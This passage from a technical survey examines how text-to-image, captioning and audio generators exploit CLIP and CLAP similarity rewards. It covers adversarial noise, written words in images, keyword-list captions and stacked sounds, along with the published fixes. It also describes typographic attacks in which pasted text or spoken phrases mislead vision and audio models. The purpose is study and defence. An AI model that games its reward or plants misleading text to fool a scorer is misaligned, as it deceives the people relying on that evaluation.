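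In a second test, which used no attack, Ganz and Elad blended good edits with increasing amounts of random noise and scored the mixtures. Ordinary CLIP scored the noisy versions higher than the clean image up to a noise share of 45%. (The printed formula applies this percentage to the image, but the description of the results only makes sense if it applies to the noise.) The energy-based model's score fell as the noise increased. This is perhaps the paper's most worrying result for anyone who uses plain CLIP as a reward, because the score may not penalize even ordinary, visible noise. Any pressure to keep the picture clean would then have to come from the generator or another term in the reward.

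Ganz and Elad also generated 30,000 images by pixel optimization alone and compared them with real photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photos. They measured similarity with a separate, ordinary CLIP model (ViT-B/32) and multiplied the scores by 100.

| Scorer that guided the pixels | Views | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, large | One | 82.0 | 30.3 |
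| CLIPAG, large | Many | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| Energy-based CLIP, large | One | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Energy-based CLIP, ViT-B/32 | One | 68.3 | 34.5 |

Both measures improve from the first CLIPAG row to the second. The large energy-based model made much more realistic images than CLIPAG with many views, but the ordinary CLIP gave them a lower score. The small energy-based model, which has the same architecture as the evaluating CLIP, got the highest score, but its images were less realistic than those of any other row except the first. Choosing between these scorers by CLIP score would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one. None of them comes close to GLIDE's Fréchet distance of 12.2, so a repaired scorer can't replace a generator.

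### Errors of meaning

All these repairs target patterns that people can't see or can't read, and they do much less to prevent a clear picture of the wrong thing. Ganz and Elad tested their images on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks separately whether colours, shapes, textures and positions match the prompt. Because they used no generator, the images show fairly directly what the scorer encodes. The largest energy-based model scored 0.57 on colour, ahead of Stable Diffusion 2 with 0.51. On spatial relations, such as which object is to the left of another, it scored 0.08, against 0.13 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.12 for the older version 1.4. Ganz and Elad attribute the low spatial score to CLIP's known weakness with spatial arrangements.

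This is unsurprising given how the models are trained. FARE trains a model to reproduce the original CLIP's embedding of every clean image, so the model also reproduces CLIP's mistakes about meaning. If the original gives nearly the same score to a dog on a chair and a chair on a dog, the robust version will too. The energy-based model learns to reject unrealistic images, but the fakes it trains on are generated starting from random pixels, and its training included no realistic pictures in which two objects had been swapped.

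Averaging over views has the same limit, because a misplaced object is misplaced in every view that shows it. For "a dog near a boat", FuseDream produced a boat with a sail shaped like a dog, and for "a butterfly near a boat", it produced a butterfly and no boat. BigGAN is partly responsible, since it was trained on pictures of single objects and has trouble putting two in one scene. But AugCLIP also failed to prevent these errors, even though it guided the search through thousands of candidates and a thousand further steps. Cropping doesn't help either when the optimizer writes the prompt's words into the image, because the letters remain legible in most of the crops that contain them.

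## Written words in images and repeated keywords in captions

Written words in an image can raise its CLIP score because CLIP recognizes them. On the web, a photograph of a shop often comes with a caption that repeats the name on the sign, so recognizing the letters helped CLIP pick the right caption during training. An image can therefore earn a higher similarity reward by showing an object's name as well as by showing the object. Captioning models, which write text about an image or a sound, also exploit similarity rewards, tending to produce strings of relevant words that don't form a sentence.

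### Words that outweigh the object

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that many single units in CLIP's image encoder respond to a concept in any form. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes a unit that responds to a photo of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic book character Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. By triggering that unit with written dollar signs, the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank.

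To measure how often such tricks work, Goh and colleagues printed a short text at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted how often a classifier built on CLIP's image features switched to the target category.

| Text added | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
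| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

They had searched for texts that worked well, so a random word would probably do worse. But "meow" and the dollar signs don't name their categories, so a generator may be able to raise the score with writing that is merely associated with the prompt.

In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort added correct and wrong labels to test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. CLIP classified 87.37% of the 10,000 test images correctly without labels, and all of them correctly once Fort had pasted a handwritten label with the right category onto each. A wrong label typically changed CLIP's answer to the category written on it.

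Fort then compared the labels with the kind of pixel changes that produce static. Even on an image with a correct label, changes too small to see could move CLIP's answer to a different category, usually within 100 gradient steps. When Fort alternated between adding a label and changing the pixels, the answer tended to follow whichever came last. Changing only the label's pixels often failed, so CLIP's reading of the label was harder to disrupt, although Fort notes that the label's small area may explain this.

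An optimizer that can follow the scorer's gradient to every pixel can raise the score more with static than with written words. But adding words doesn't require the scorer's gradient, and words survive the averaging over altered views that removes most static. The web images used to train generators also contain plenty of lettering. Written words should therefore come mainly from methods that use the generator to make the images, such as policy gradients.

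These were classification tests, which compare the score for the written word with the scores for other labels, whereas a reward uses only the score for one prompt. The tests show that text in an image strongly affects CLIP's image embedding, but they don't measure how much a given word would raise the cosine similarity.

Misleading text in images also affects newer models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM in which such text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. A second vision-language model used to check the first will therefore probably score images higher for the same lettering.

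### Number words above the wrong number of animals

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion with DDPO, their policy gradient method for reinforcement learning, on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The model learned to write an approximation of the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. In their example, the text "sixx ttutttas" appears above eight turtles.

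The reward in this experiment was not a CLIP score. The program computed it in two steps:

1. LLaVA, a vision-language model, looked at the image and wrote a short description of it.
2. BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, compared the description with the prompt. Black and colleagues used its recall version, which looks for the closest match in the description for each word of the prompt and averages how close those matches are.

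This reward is related to a CLIP score, although no step compares an image embedding with a text embedding. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, and Black and colleagues attribute the failure to the same susceptibility to written text. If LLaVA reads "sixx" as six and describes six turtles, every word of the prompt has a match. Recall also ignores extra words, so mentioning odd lettering in the description doesn't lower the reward much. Given the tests by Goh and colleagues, a CLIP reward would probably allow the same exploit, but the turtle images don't demonstrate this.

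Writing the number was probably easier for the generator than drawing exactly six turtles, which requires coordinating the whole picture, while a few letters fit in one corner. Policy gradients can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, so some early samples must have contained letter-like shapes that LLaVA read as a number. The spelling stayed bad, presumably because LLaVA could still recognize the number.

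Black and colleagues present this as an example and give no rate. The problem is harder to notice than static because the result looks like a normal picture of turtles, and the error shows only if someone counts them. A developer can check for it by running a text detector on images made before and after training. If lettering has become more common on prompts that don't ask for any, the developer can then paint over it and score the images again.

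The problem has not gone away with better generators. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained recent models such as FLUX.2-dev and found that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody asked for. They were using preference reward models, scorers trained on people's choices between images. Their repair is a veto. A vision-language model checks each image for such text, but only if the prompt makes it unwanted. The preference reward z, scaled so that the batch average is zero, then becomes

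z − v × max(z, 0)

where v is 1 if the checker found garbled text and 0 otherwise. An image with z = 1.5 drops to 0, while one with z = −0.5 stays where it is. A clean image gets no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by pleasing the checker. It can still gain from text that the checker overlooks.

### Scorers that ignore writing

Another approach is to make the scorer worse at reading text in images. *Not What You Asked For* describes earlier work that traced CLIP's sensitivity to text to certain attention heads, small components in the later layers of the image encoder. These heads copy information about the letters into the summary CLIP uses to compute similarity. *Dyslexify* (2025) switches them off without retraining. It reports that this improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading text, and reduced accuracy by less than 1% on the ordinary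 version.

A developer could use such a model as the reward, but a scorer that ignores writing can't be used to check whether a bakery sign shows the name given in the prompt. The *Dyslexify* results also come from existing images, whereas an optimizer would search for whatever sensitivity to text remained. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) tests its own method for suppressing the effect on neon signs, speech balloons, street signs, billboards, engraved plates, three-dimensional lettering and watermarks. Any of these could look like a natural part of a generated scene.

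The equivalent in audio would be a generator that speaks its prompt aloud, but no published work appears to document one. Other audio models do mistake speech about a sound for the sound itself. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), a recording with no car horn begins with a voice asking whether one has just sounded. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that accepts audio, described a loud horn-like noise and, when asked, placed the horn between 0:08 and 0:12. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tests models on video by repeating a short misleading phrase over the whole soundtrack. The same test would work for a CLAP model before a training run, by mixing the spoken prompt into unrelated recordings and measuring how far the score rises.

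### Captions that turn into keyword lists

The effect of a similarity reward is easy to see when the generator writes captions, because its output is only words. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* trained a captioning model for 15 rounds on human captions from MS-COCO, then for 25 more with one of several rewards. Besides CLIPScore, the researchers measured CIDEr, which counts the word sequences a caption shares with human captions of the same image, giving more weight to distinctive ones. They also tested whether another program could use the caption alone to find the right image in the test set.

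| Training | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr reward | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore reward | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore rewards | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore and grammar rewards | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

When CLIPScore was the only reward, it rose from 0.758 to 0.860 (from 0.303 to 0.344 in raw cosine similarity), while CIDEr fell from 110.3 to 11.2. A caption for a picture of parked aircraft began reasonably but ended with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn", and one about cyclists ended with "motion stance p".

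Yet the captions did carry information, since a search program using them found the right image nearly twice as often as before, and more often than it did with human captions (29.5%). The search program was a CLIP model of the same version that computed the CLIPScores in the table, so some of the improvement may come from words that help only a CLIP model identify the image.

Better evidence comes from people who listed what they saw in 1,000 images. The CLIPScore-trained captions contained 26.4% of the words people used for objects, up from 13.0%, and 20.8% of the words they used for the background, up from 11.6%. Long captions have an advantage on this measure because useless words don't lower the score. Still, some of the additions are real details, such as the blue advertisement in the caption about the cyclists, which none of the human captions for that image mentioned.

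CIDEr makes the damage look somewhat worse than it is, because it also penalizes correct descriptions that use unusual words. Captions from the model trained with an added grammar reward scored 39 points below the original model's on CIDEr, yet people chose them slightly more often, in 49% of comparisons against 42%, with the rest tied. But the examples leave little doubt that the sentences really had broken down in the captions that scored 11.2.

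Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) reproduced the failure with a different captioning model in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*. CIDEr fell from 112.4 to 1.1, and the average number of repeated words per caption rose from 1.5 to 11.2. They report that the model began to exploit the reward within a few steps, and they attribute this to the same bag-of-words effect that others found in CLAP. Word order hardly affects the score, so adding another relevant word may raise the reward even if it ruins the sentence, and the similarity itself puts no limit on these additions.

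### A reward for grammar

The repair in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* adds a grammar score to the similarity:

reward = 2 × CLIPScore(image, caption) + g(caption)

Here g is the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the caption is grammatical. A small network with two layers, the grammar head, computes it from CLIP's text embedding. To train it, the researchers took human captions as good examples, with the label y = 1. For bad examples, with y = 0, they damaged the same captions by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. The standard loss for such a yes-or-no task is

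loss = −y ln g − (1 − y) ln(1 − g)

(The paper prints only the first term, which would give the damaged captions no influence.) The researchers trained CLIP's text encoder together with the grammar head and kept the original contrastive loss, so that the embedding would still match images and also reflect whether a sentence is intact.

The numbers in the table give an idea of how the two parts of the reward balance. Going from the grammar-trained captions back to keyword lists would raise CLIPScore by about 0.067, which adds 0.134 to the reward. That is worth doing only if g falls by less than 0.134. If the grammar head recognizes the keyword list and g drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the reward changes by 0.134 − 0.8, a net fall of about 0.67, and training moves away from it. (The calculation is rough, since retraining the text encoder also changes the similarity scores somewhat.)

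The added grammar term brought CIDEr back up to 71.0 and removed most of the repeated words, while CLIPScore kept about a third of its gain. Ten people then compared captions for 50 images. They preferred the grammar-trained captions to those from a model trained with the CIDEr reward, 51% to 31%. The lead over the model trained only on human captions was small, and the two were nearly tied on relations between objects, at 44.6% to 44.2%. CLIP represents relations between objects poorly, which would explain the near tie. A grammar score can't detect these errors, because a caption with the wrong relation, such as "a chair on a dog", can still be grammatical.

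### Penalties for repetition and length

Audio captioning models fail in the same way under a CLAP reward. Ahn, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing CLAP Reward with LLM Feedback*, trained on AudioCaps and measured the fluency error rate using a program that looks for errors in the sentences. Their CIDEr values are on a scale 100 times smaller than those in the table above.

| Training | CIDEr | Fluency error rate |
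|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.604 | 0.018 |
| CIDEr reward | 0.729 | 0.413 |
| CLAP reward alone | 0.017 | 0.832 |
| CLAP reward with repetition penalty | 0.400 | 0.083 |
| The same, plus a language model's ratings | 0.411 | 0.026 |

In the second row, rewarding overlap with human captions also caused many language errors, but the captions kept far more of the expected wording than they did with the CLAP reward alone.

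The repetition penalty is very simple:

penalty = 0.1 × (total words − different words)

For each recording, the program samples a caption and takes the difference between its CLAP score and that of a comparison caption. It then subtracts the penalty, and if the result is negative, it sets it to zero:

reward = max(0, CLAP score − comparison score − penalty)

It computes this once against the model's own most likely caption and once against a human caption, then averages the two results.

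For another dataset, the CIDEr-trained model produced the caption "A musical instrument is playing a musical instrument in the background". Eight of its eleven words are different, since "a", "musical" and "instrument" each occur twice, so the penalty is 0.1 × (11 − 8) = 0.3. If its CLAP score were 0.45 and the comparison caption's were 0.40, the penalty would exceed the lead of 0.05. The reward would then be zero, and training would not make this caption more likely.

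A penalty of 0.1 per repeated word is severe, since even accurate human captions have an average CLAP score of only about 0.4. Ahn and colleagues show "Wind is blowing hard and an aircraft engine is running" as a good caption from their own method, but it loses 0.1 for repeating "is". It therefore gets a reward only if it beats the comparison by more than 0.1. The formula penalizes a second "is" or "a" as much as a second "instrument", so it discourages many ordinary sentences. Exempting articles and auxiliary verbs would make the penalty more selective.

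The penalty for repeated words also misses keyword lists without repeats. "Dog bark yard fence wind" gets no penalty because all five words are different. To catch such lists, Ahn and colleagues added ratings from LLaMA 3, a language model that scored the captions on naturalness, grammar, relevance, diversity and detail. These ratings made up 70% of the final reward. Used alone, they gave a fluency error rate of 0.253, so the word count improved fluency more than the ratings did. Combining the two worked best.

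Thirty people rated captions from the combined method for 20 recordings per dataset. On AudioCaps, the captions scored 4.53 out of 5 for naturalness and 3.82 for relevance, against 4.37 and 3.64 for the model without reinforcement learning, but these differences are within the margins of error. The improvement was clearer on the other dataset, Clotho, where naturalness rose from 2.73 to 4.22 and relevance from 3.69 to 4.12. CIDEr had fallen by about a third on both datasets, which again suggests that a moderate drop in CIDEr can simply reflect different wording.

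Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, used a reward closer to what people want and still ran into a simple exploit. They trained a small network on top of CLAP's embeddings to predict which of two captions people would choose. In early experiments the captioning model mostly raised this reward by writing longer captions. Their remedy subtracts a length penalty from the reward whenever a caption has more than L₀ words:

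penalty = α × (1 − L₀/L) × (L − L₀)

L is the caption's length, L₀ is 13 and, for AudioCaps, α is 0.4. At 15 words the penalty is 0.4 × 0.133 × 2, or about 0.11. At 20 words it is 0.4 × 0.35 × 7 = 0.98, enough to cancel almost the whole reward, which ranges from 0 to 1. The penalty therefore allows slightly long captions but prevents very long ones from scoring well.

People preferred captions from the model trained with this penalty to the original model's in 48% of comparisons on ordinary AudioCaps clips and 54% on difficult ones, excluding ties. On the company's own recordings, the figures were 53% and 59%. Preventing the exploit made training usable, but the gain was modest and came mostly from clips the original model had described badly.

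### Learning from the captioner's own mistakes

Each of these penalties targets a fault that the researchers had already noticed. Moratelli and colleagues instead trained the scorer on whatever faults the optimization produced. They let captioning models overoptimize CLIPScore and a related score, PAC-S, then continued CLIP's contrastive training with two of the resulting bad captions per image as additional wrong answers. For a batch of N images, CLIP now had to match each image to its true caption among 3N texts instead of N. The energy-based CLIP described earlier was similarly trained on images that exploit its own score.

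With the retrained CLIP as the reward, CIDEr was 81.4, compared with 1.1 for ordinary CLIPScore. Captions contained an average of 2.6 repeated words instead of 11.2, and some repetition is normal because most English captions use "a" more than once. CLIPScore still rose from 0.755 to 0.800, so the captions kept much of the extra detail.

Moratelli and colleagues also tried bad captions made by hand, repeating, removing, swapping or replacing words to imitate the typical faults. These gave a CIDEr of only 41.2, and adding them to the real failures lowered the result from 81.4 to 60.4. Randomly damaged captions are evidently too different from the ones an optimizer finds. A developer whose captioning model has already collapsed under a CLIP reward should therefore keep the broken captions as training data for the scorer. Moratelli and colleagues collected theirs only once, before the final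 training run, so a longer run could still produce faults that were missing from the retrained scorer's training data.

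## What happens when audio generators are optimized for CLAP

Image captioning models trained on a CLIP reward add relevant words until the captions become ungrammatical. A sound generator trained on a CLAP reward could add relevant sounds in the same way. For the prompt "a dog barks, then thunder rolls", it could play the bark and the thunder at the same time, and a scorer that ignores order would still give the clip a high score.

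### A toy model of stacked sounds

Suppose that every kind of sound has its own direction in the embedding space, at right angles to all the others. Let b be a vector of length 1 for barking and t one for thunder. The caption's embedding is the sum of its events, scaled back to length 1:

caption = (b + t) / √2

A clip's embedding is likewise the scaled sum of the events in it. A clip with only the bark has the embedding b. Since b · b = 1 and b · t = 0, its score is

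cos = b · (b + t) / √2 = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

A clip with both sounds has the same embedding as the caption and scores 1, whatever the timing. More generally, if the caption names n events and the clip contains k of them plus m sounds that the prompt didn't mention, then

score = k / √(n × (k + m))

| Clip | Score for "a dog barks, then thunder rolls" |
|---|---|
| Bark only | 0.71 |
| Bark, then thunder | 1.00 |
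| Thunder, then bark | 1.00 |
| Bark and thunder at once | 1.00 |
| Bark and thunder at once, plus a car engine | 0.82 |

Real recordings with accurate captions average only about 0.4, so the toy scores are useful for ranking clips but not for predicting actual values.

The reward encourages stacking because it falls sharply when a sound is missing but does not fall when the order is wrong. Playing two sounds together is presumably also easier for a generator than fitting them one after the other into a short clip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before training 60% of clips contain only one of the two events, 30% contain both at once, and 10% contain both in the right order. Stacked and correctly ordered clips earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning makes both more likely by the same factor. Once the one-event clips have disappeared, 75% of clips are stacked and 25% are correct.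 Training has raised the share of correct clips from 10% to 25%, but the reward provides no incentive to raise it further.

With longer clips, the reward can favour stacking sounds throughout the clip over playing them in the prompted order. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) used a reward from MuLan, a music counterpart of CLAP trained on 10-second clips. Because its generator produced 30-second clips, *MusicRL* split each one into three segments, scored every segment against the whole prompt and averaged the scores. In the toy model, a clip with the bark in the first segment, both sounds in the second and thunder in the third would score (0.71 + 1 + 0.71)/3, or about 0.80, while a clip with both sounds throughout would score 1. The averaging may do little harm for music, since most music prompts describe a style or a set of instruments rather than a sequence, but it could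 do a lot of harm for sound effects that need events in a particular order.

### Evidence for stacking

The assumption that order doesn't matter has good support. Cheng and Lerch (2026), in *Don't CLAP*, made 300 pairs of music clips that differed only in which of two instruments entered first. Four contrastive models, including versions of LAION-CLAP and Microsoft's CLAP, had to match each clip to "A enters before B" or "B enters before A". They were right 49.7% to 53.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the information about order is already missing from the text embedding. In a related test, swapping the instruments' properties or order in a caption moved its embedding less than replacing words with synonyms did, even though only the swap changed the meaning.

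The toy model's penalty for unrequested sounds is less certain. *Human-CLAP* (2025) is one of several papers to note that some captions in the training data leave out sounds that are in the recording. Training then pulls a recording of barking, thunder and traffic towards a caption that mentions only barking and thunder. This should make the score penalize extra sounds less than the formula suggests, though how much less is unknown.

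No published study appears to show a generator stacking sound events when optimized for a CLAP reward. Stacking is therefore a prediction, based on what CLAP is insensitive to and on how captioning models behave.

The closest observed case involves a reward other than CLAP similarity. In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicts which of two music clips people prefer, based partly on LAION-CLAP embeddings. During training, they gave the generator each clip's predicted score as an extra input, so that a user could later ask for a high score. The generator was supposed to make instrumental music, but when the scores came from full mixes, which often included singing, it learned to insert voice-like artifacts that raised the score. The Fréchet distance from real instrumental music was 0.515, compared with 0.337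 when the scores came from the instrumental parts alone. Even with the instrumental scores, Kim and colleagues ran each output through a vocal remover three times.

This shows that a generator can add a layer of sound to raise a learned audio score. But the case differs from stacking because the score measured preference and the prompt did not specify voices.

Stacking is fairly easy to test for. Before training, a developer can combine recordings of two sounds in both orders and overlapped, then compare the CLAP scores. After training, the developer can use a detector that marks when each sound starts and stops to check whether sounds overlap more often than they did before training on prompts containing "then" or "followed by".

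### A CLAP reward that worsened other metrics

In March 2026, two groups published results from training text-to-audio generators with GRPO on a CLAP reward, and their results point in different directions. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation*, started from TangoFlux. They first trained it further on an internal Microsoft dataset with richer captions written by a language model. Then they compared four rewards:

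- the CLAP score
- the Fréchet distance between generated and real clips
- label divergence, which compares individual clips
- a weighted sum of all three

Label divergence compares a generated clip with the real recording for the same prompt. A tagger estimates how likely each of several hundred sound classes is to be present in each one, and the metric is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Papers often call this metric "KL", but it is different from the KL penalty.

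| Reward | CLAP score | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Label divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.546 ± 0.034 | 161.9 ± 5.5 | 1.028 ± 0.011 |
| CLAP score | 0.565 ± 0.033 | 171.8 ± 5.5 | 1.060 ± 0.014 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.553 ± 0.027 | 157.7 ± 5.3 | 1.090 ± 0.018 |
| Label divergence | 0.559 ± 0.030 | 167.5 ± 6.4 | 1.021 ± 0.018 |
| Weighted sum | 0.567 ± 0.030 | 158.8 ± 5.7 | 1.012 ± 0.019 |

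(The paper labels the starting model simply "TangoFlux" in this comparison, but the figures belong to the version with richer captions.)

With the CLAP reward alone, the CLAP score rose while the Fréchet distance and label divergence got worse. No other reward produced this pattern. It looks like overoptimization, but the evidence is weak. The CLAP score rose by 0.020, less than its reported spread of about 0.033. The evidence that the other two metrics got worse is somewhat stronger, since the Fréchet distance worsened by 9.9, nearly twice its spread, and label divergence by 0.032, between two and three times its spread.

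The paper doesn't explain what the ± values measure. If they are standard errors of independent measurements, the three changes are about 0.4, 1.3 and 1.8 standard errors of the difference, all below the usual significance threshold of about 2. If they measure variation between clips, the averages could be much more precise than they look.

CLAP wasn't the only reward with a side effect. Training on the Fréchet distance raised label divergence by 0.062, the largest change relative to its spread in the whole comparison. The CLAP score, meanwhile, rose under every reward, including the two that didn't contain it. A higher CLAP score therefore reveals little about which kind of training a generator went through or whether the other metrics improved. The weighted sum gave the best CLAP score and label divergence and the second-best Fréchet distance. (Another design, in *AV-GRPO* (2026), adds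 the quality rewards only once a group's average CLAP score passes a threshold.)

The CLAP reward also raised the CLAP score much less than richer captions did. Training on those captions had already raised the score from 0.326 to 0.546, about eleven times as much as the reward added afterwards.

Gu and colleagues did not test with listeners, so it is unclear whether anyone would notice the difference. The metrics can't confirm stacking either. Extra sounds would probably raise label divergence, but so would missing sounds or noise that causes tagging errors. Two sounds in the wrong order might not raise it, because the tagger's probabilities describe the clip as a whole.

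### A CLAP reward that improved other metrics

Li and colleagues, whose GRPO method appeared earlier, found almost the same gain in CLAP score, but their other metrics did not get worse. Their generator, Resonate, is a flow model with 470 million parameters. They trained it for 1,000 steps on AudioCaps prompts and tested it on 1,500 prompts from another benchmark, many of which describe several sounds at once or in sequence.

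They compared the CLAP reward with AQAScore, a scorer of a different kind. Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026), in *AQAScore*, ask an audio-language model, a language model that accepts sound as input, whether a clip contains the sound events in the text. They don't use the written answer. Instead, they take the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible answers:

AQAScore = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

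If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75. AQAScore had a linear correlation of 0.544 with one set of human relevance ratings, compared with 0.448 for the best of five CLAP models. On a second set, the lead was smaller, at 0.518 compared with 0.472.

| Reward | CLAP score | AQAScore | Production quality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.458 | 0.651 | 5.923 | 5.238 |
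| CLAP score | 0.479 | 0.711 | 6.063 | 5.276 |
| AQAScore | 0.476 | 0.737 | 6.064 | 5.328 |

The last two columns come from a model that predicts how people would rate the audio. With the CLAP reward, all four scores rose. AQAScore rose by 0.060, about 70% of its gain when AQAScore itself was the reward, and production quality improved by almost the same amount under both rewards. This is the best evidence that moderate optimization for CLAP can improve a sound generator, since neither AQAScore nor the quality predictor was used in the CLAP-only training.

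The comparison between the two rewards is less reliable. Li and colleagues computed the AQAScore reward with Qwen2.5-Omni and used its successor, Qwen3-Omni, for the evaluation to reduce the risk of reward hacking, but two models from one family may share mistakes. Some of the AQAScore-trained version's 0.026 lead in AQAScore over the CLAP-trained version could therefore come from sounds that both Qwen models score too highly. The AQAScore gain from training with the CLAP reward doesn't have this problem, because CLAP and Qwen are very different models.

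Ten audio experts rated ten clips per system on a scale from 1 to 5. The AQAScore-trained version scored 3.83 for relevance to the prompt and 3.86 for overall quality, compared with 3.37 and 3.44 for the reference model. The experts didn't rate the CLAP-trained version, but they rated TangoFlux, which Hung and colleagues had trained on pairs ranked by CLAP. It scored 3.66 for relevance, the highest of the three older systems. Without ratings of TangoFlux before that training, it's unclear how much CLAP contributed to this score.

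These results don't rule out stacking. AQAScore is based on asking a model whether the clip contains the described events, so a clip with all of them at once may well get a confident "yes". Kuan and colleagues describe AQAScore as more sensitive than CLAP to event order. But in Cheng and Lerch's order test, Qwen2-Audio, an older model from the same family, was right only 53.7% of the time. It had done much better on an earlier version of the test, but mostly by picking the caption that seemed more plausible without the audio.

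The two groups may have gotten such different results from the same kind of training partly because they measured different things. The Fréchet distance and label divergence compare the output with real recordings, while the quality predictor doesn't. Real recordings are often noisy. When Li and colleagues gave their generator more ordinary training on AudioCaps recordings, its predicted production quality fell from 5.923 to 5.764, which they blamed on the poor sound of many of the recordings. A generator can therefore sound cleaner while its output becomes less like real recordings, so both sets of results could be correct.

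The training also differed. Li and colleagues' generator started from a lower CLAP score, though on different test prompts, and may have had more real mistakes left to fix. They also report a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04. Neither paper varies these factors in a way that would settle the question. A developer who saw only the CLAP score would have seen a rise of about 0.02 in both runs.

### Text-similarity rewards for music

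In *DRAGON*, Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model that generates 32-second pieces of instrumental music. Before each training step, the model generates two new pieces per prompt, so the pairs reflect its current output. When CLAP is the reward, the piece with the higher CLAP score is treated as the preferred one.

On 2,185 test prompts, the average CLAP score rose from 0.300 to 0.317 after training. The trained model's piece had a higher CLAP score than the original model's on 60.1% of prompts, and a higher score from a predictor of musical appeal on 68.7%.

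Predicted appeal improved more than the reward itself, but any change that exploits the CLAP encoder could raise both numbers. The appeal predictor uses a CLAP audio encoder with a kernel regression (a simple statistical method) on top, fitted to people's ratings of 1,676 clips. Fréchet distances computed with the generator's own audio encoder, which has no connection to CLAP, provide more independent evidence. Bai and colleagues treated each piece as a small set of short excerpts and measured its distance from two collections of real music. The trained model's piece was closer to one collection on 64.9% of prompts and to the other on 61.4%. As in Resonate, a modest increase in CLAP score came with improvements on other measures.

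Their listening test left out the CLAP-trained model, but it shows how much to discount predicted appeal. Twenty-one people compared pieces from two other trained models with pieces from the original:

| Reward | Wins according to the predictor | Wins according to listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted appeal | 85.2% | 60.2% |
| Fréchet distance of each piece from real music | 78.3% | 61.0% |
| CLAP score | 68.7% | Not tested |

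In both tested cases, well over half of the predicted advantage disappeared. If the CLAP-trained model lost about the same share as the model in the second row, listeners would choose its pieces around 57% of the time. This is a rough guess, especially since the listeners heard only five-second excerpts for a subset of the prompts.

Another experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests that part of a CLAP score has little to do with the prompt. They rewarded pieces for being close to the CLAP text embeddings of a whole collection of music captions, without using each piece's own prompt. The resulting model beat the original on CLAP score for 65.4% of prompts, more often than the model trained on the CLAP score itself did. One possible explanation is the modality gap, since moving the audio embeddings towards the text region may raise their similarity to almost any music caption. The captions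 may also describe good music, and resembling them may have made the pieces better, since predicted appeal rose too. Either way, a small increase in average CLAP score doesn't prove that the generator follows prompts more closely. One way to check is to score the outputs against other users' prompts as well. If those scores rise as much as the scores for the right prompts, the match hasn't improved.

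Cideron and colleagues obtained a much larger increase. They trained MusicLM, a Google music generator that produces audio as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model produces text. With MuLan similarity as the only reward, the MuLan score rose from 0.58 to 0.71. A separate model's estimate of acoustic quality also rose, from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. The MuLan score may have been easier to raise because MusicLM already used MuLan to interpret its prompts, so the generator and the reward shared an embedding space.

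Raters did not evaluate the model trained on MuLan alone, but they did evaluate one trained on both MuLan and acoustic quality, which reached the same MuLan score of 0.71 and a quality estimate of 4.4. Excluding ties, they preferred it to the original model in 83% of comparisons. So a large increase in text similarity is at least compatible with better music when the model is also rewarded for acoustic quality. It is unclear how much of the preference came from the closer match with the text, because raters considered the match, sound quality and general appeal together.

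Cideron and colleagues also trained a reward model on 300,000 choices that users had made between two clips. Optimizing MusicLM for this preference reward at first reduced text similarity only slightly, lowering the MuLan score from 0.58 to 0.55, and raters preferred the result to the original in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. With further training, the preference reward kept rising while the MuLan score dropped sharply. The researchers report that overoptimization of the preference reward began after fewer than 2,000 steps, whereas the other rewards took about 10,000 steps to optimize.

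In this case, training didn't reward the similarity score, so the score could serve as an independent measure, and it showed that the generator was drifting away from its prompts. It was nearly useless for predicting what users like, though, since they preferred the clip with the higher MuLan score in only 51.6% of pairs. Music is partly a matter of taste, and even the researchers' own choices agreed with those of users only 60% of the time. Users also weren't told to judge how well the clips matched the prompt. The result therefore shows only that users chose mostly for other reasons, not that MuLan measures the match badly.

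### Searching synthesizer settings

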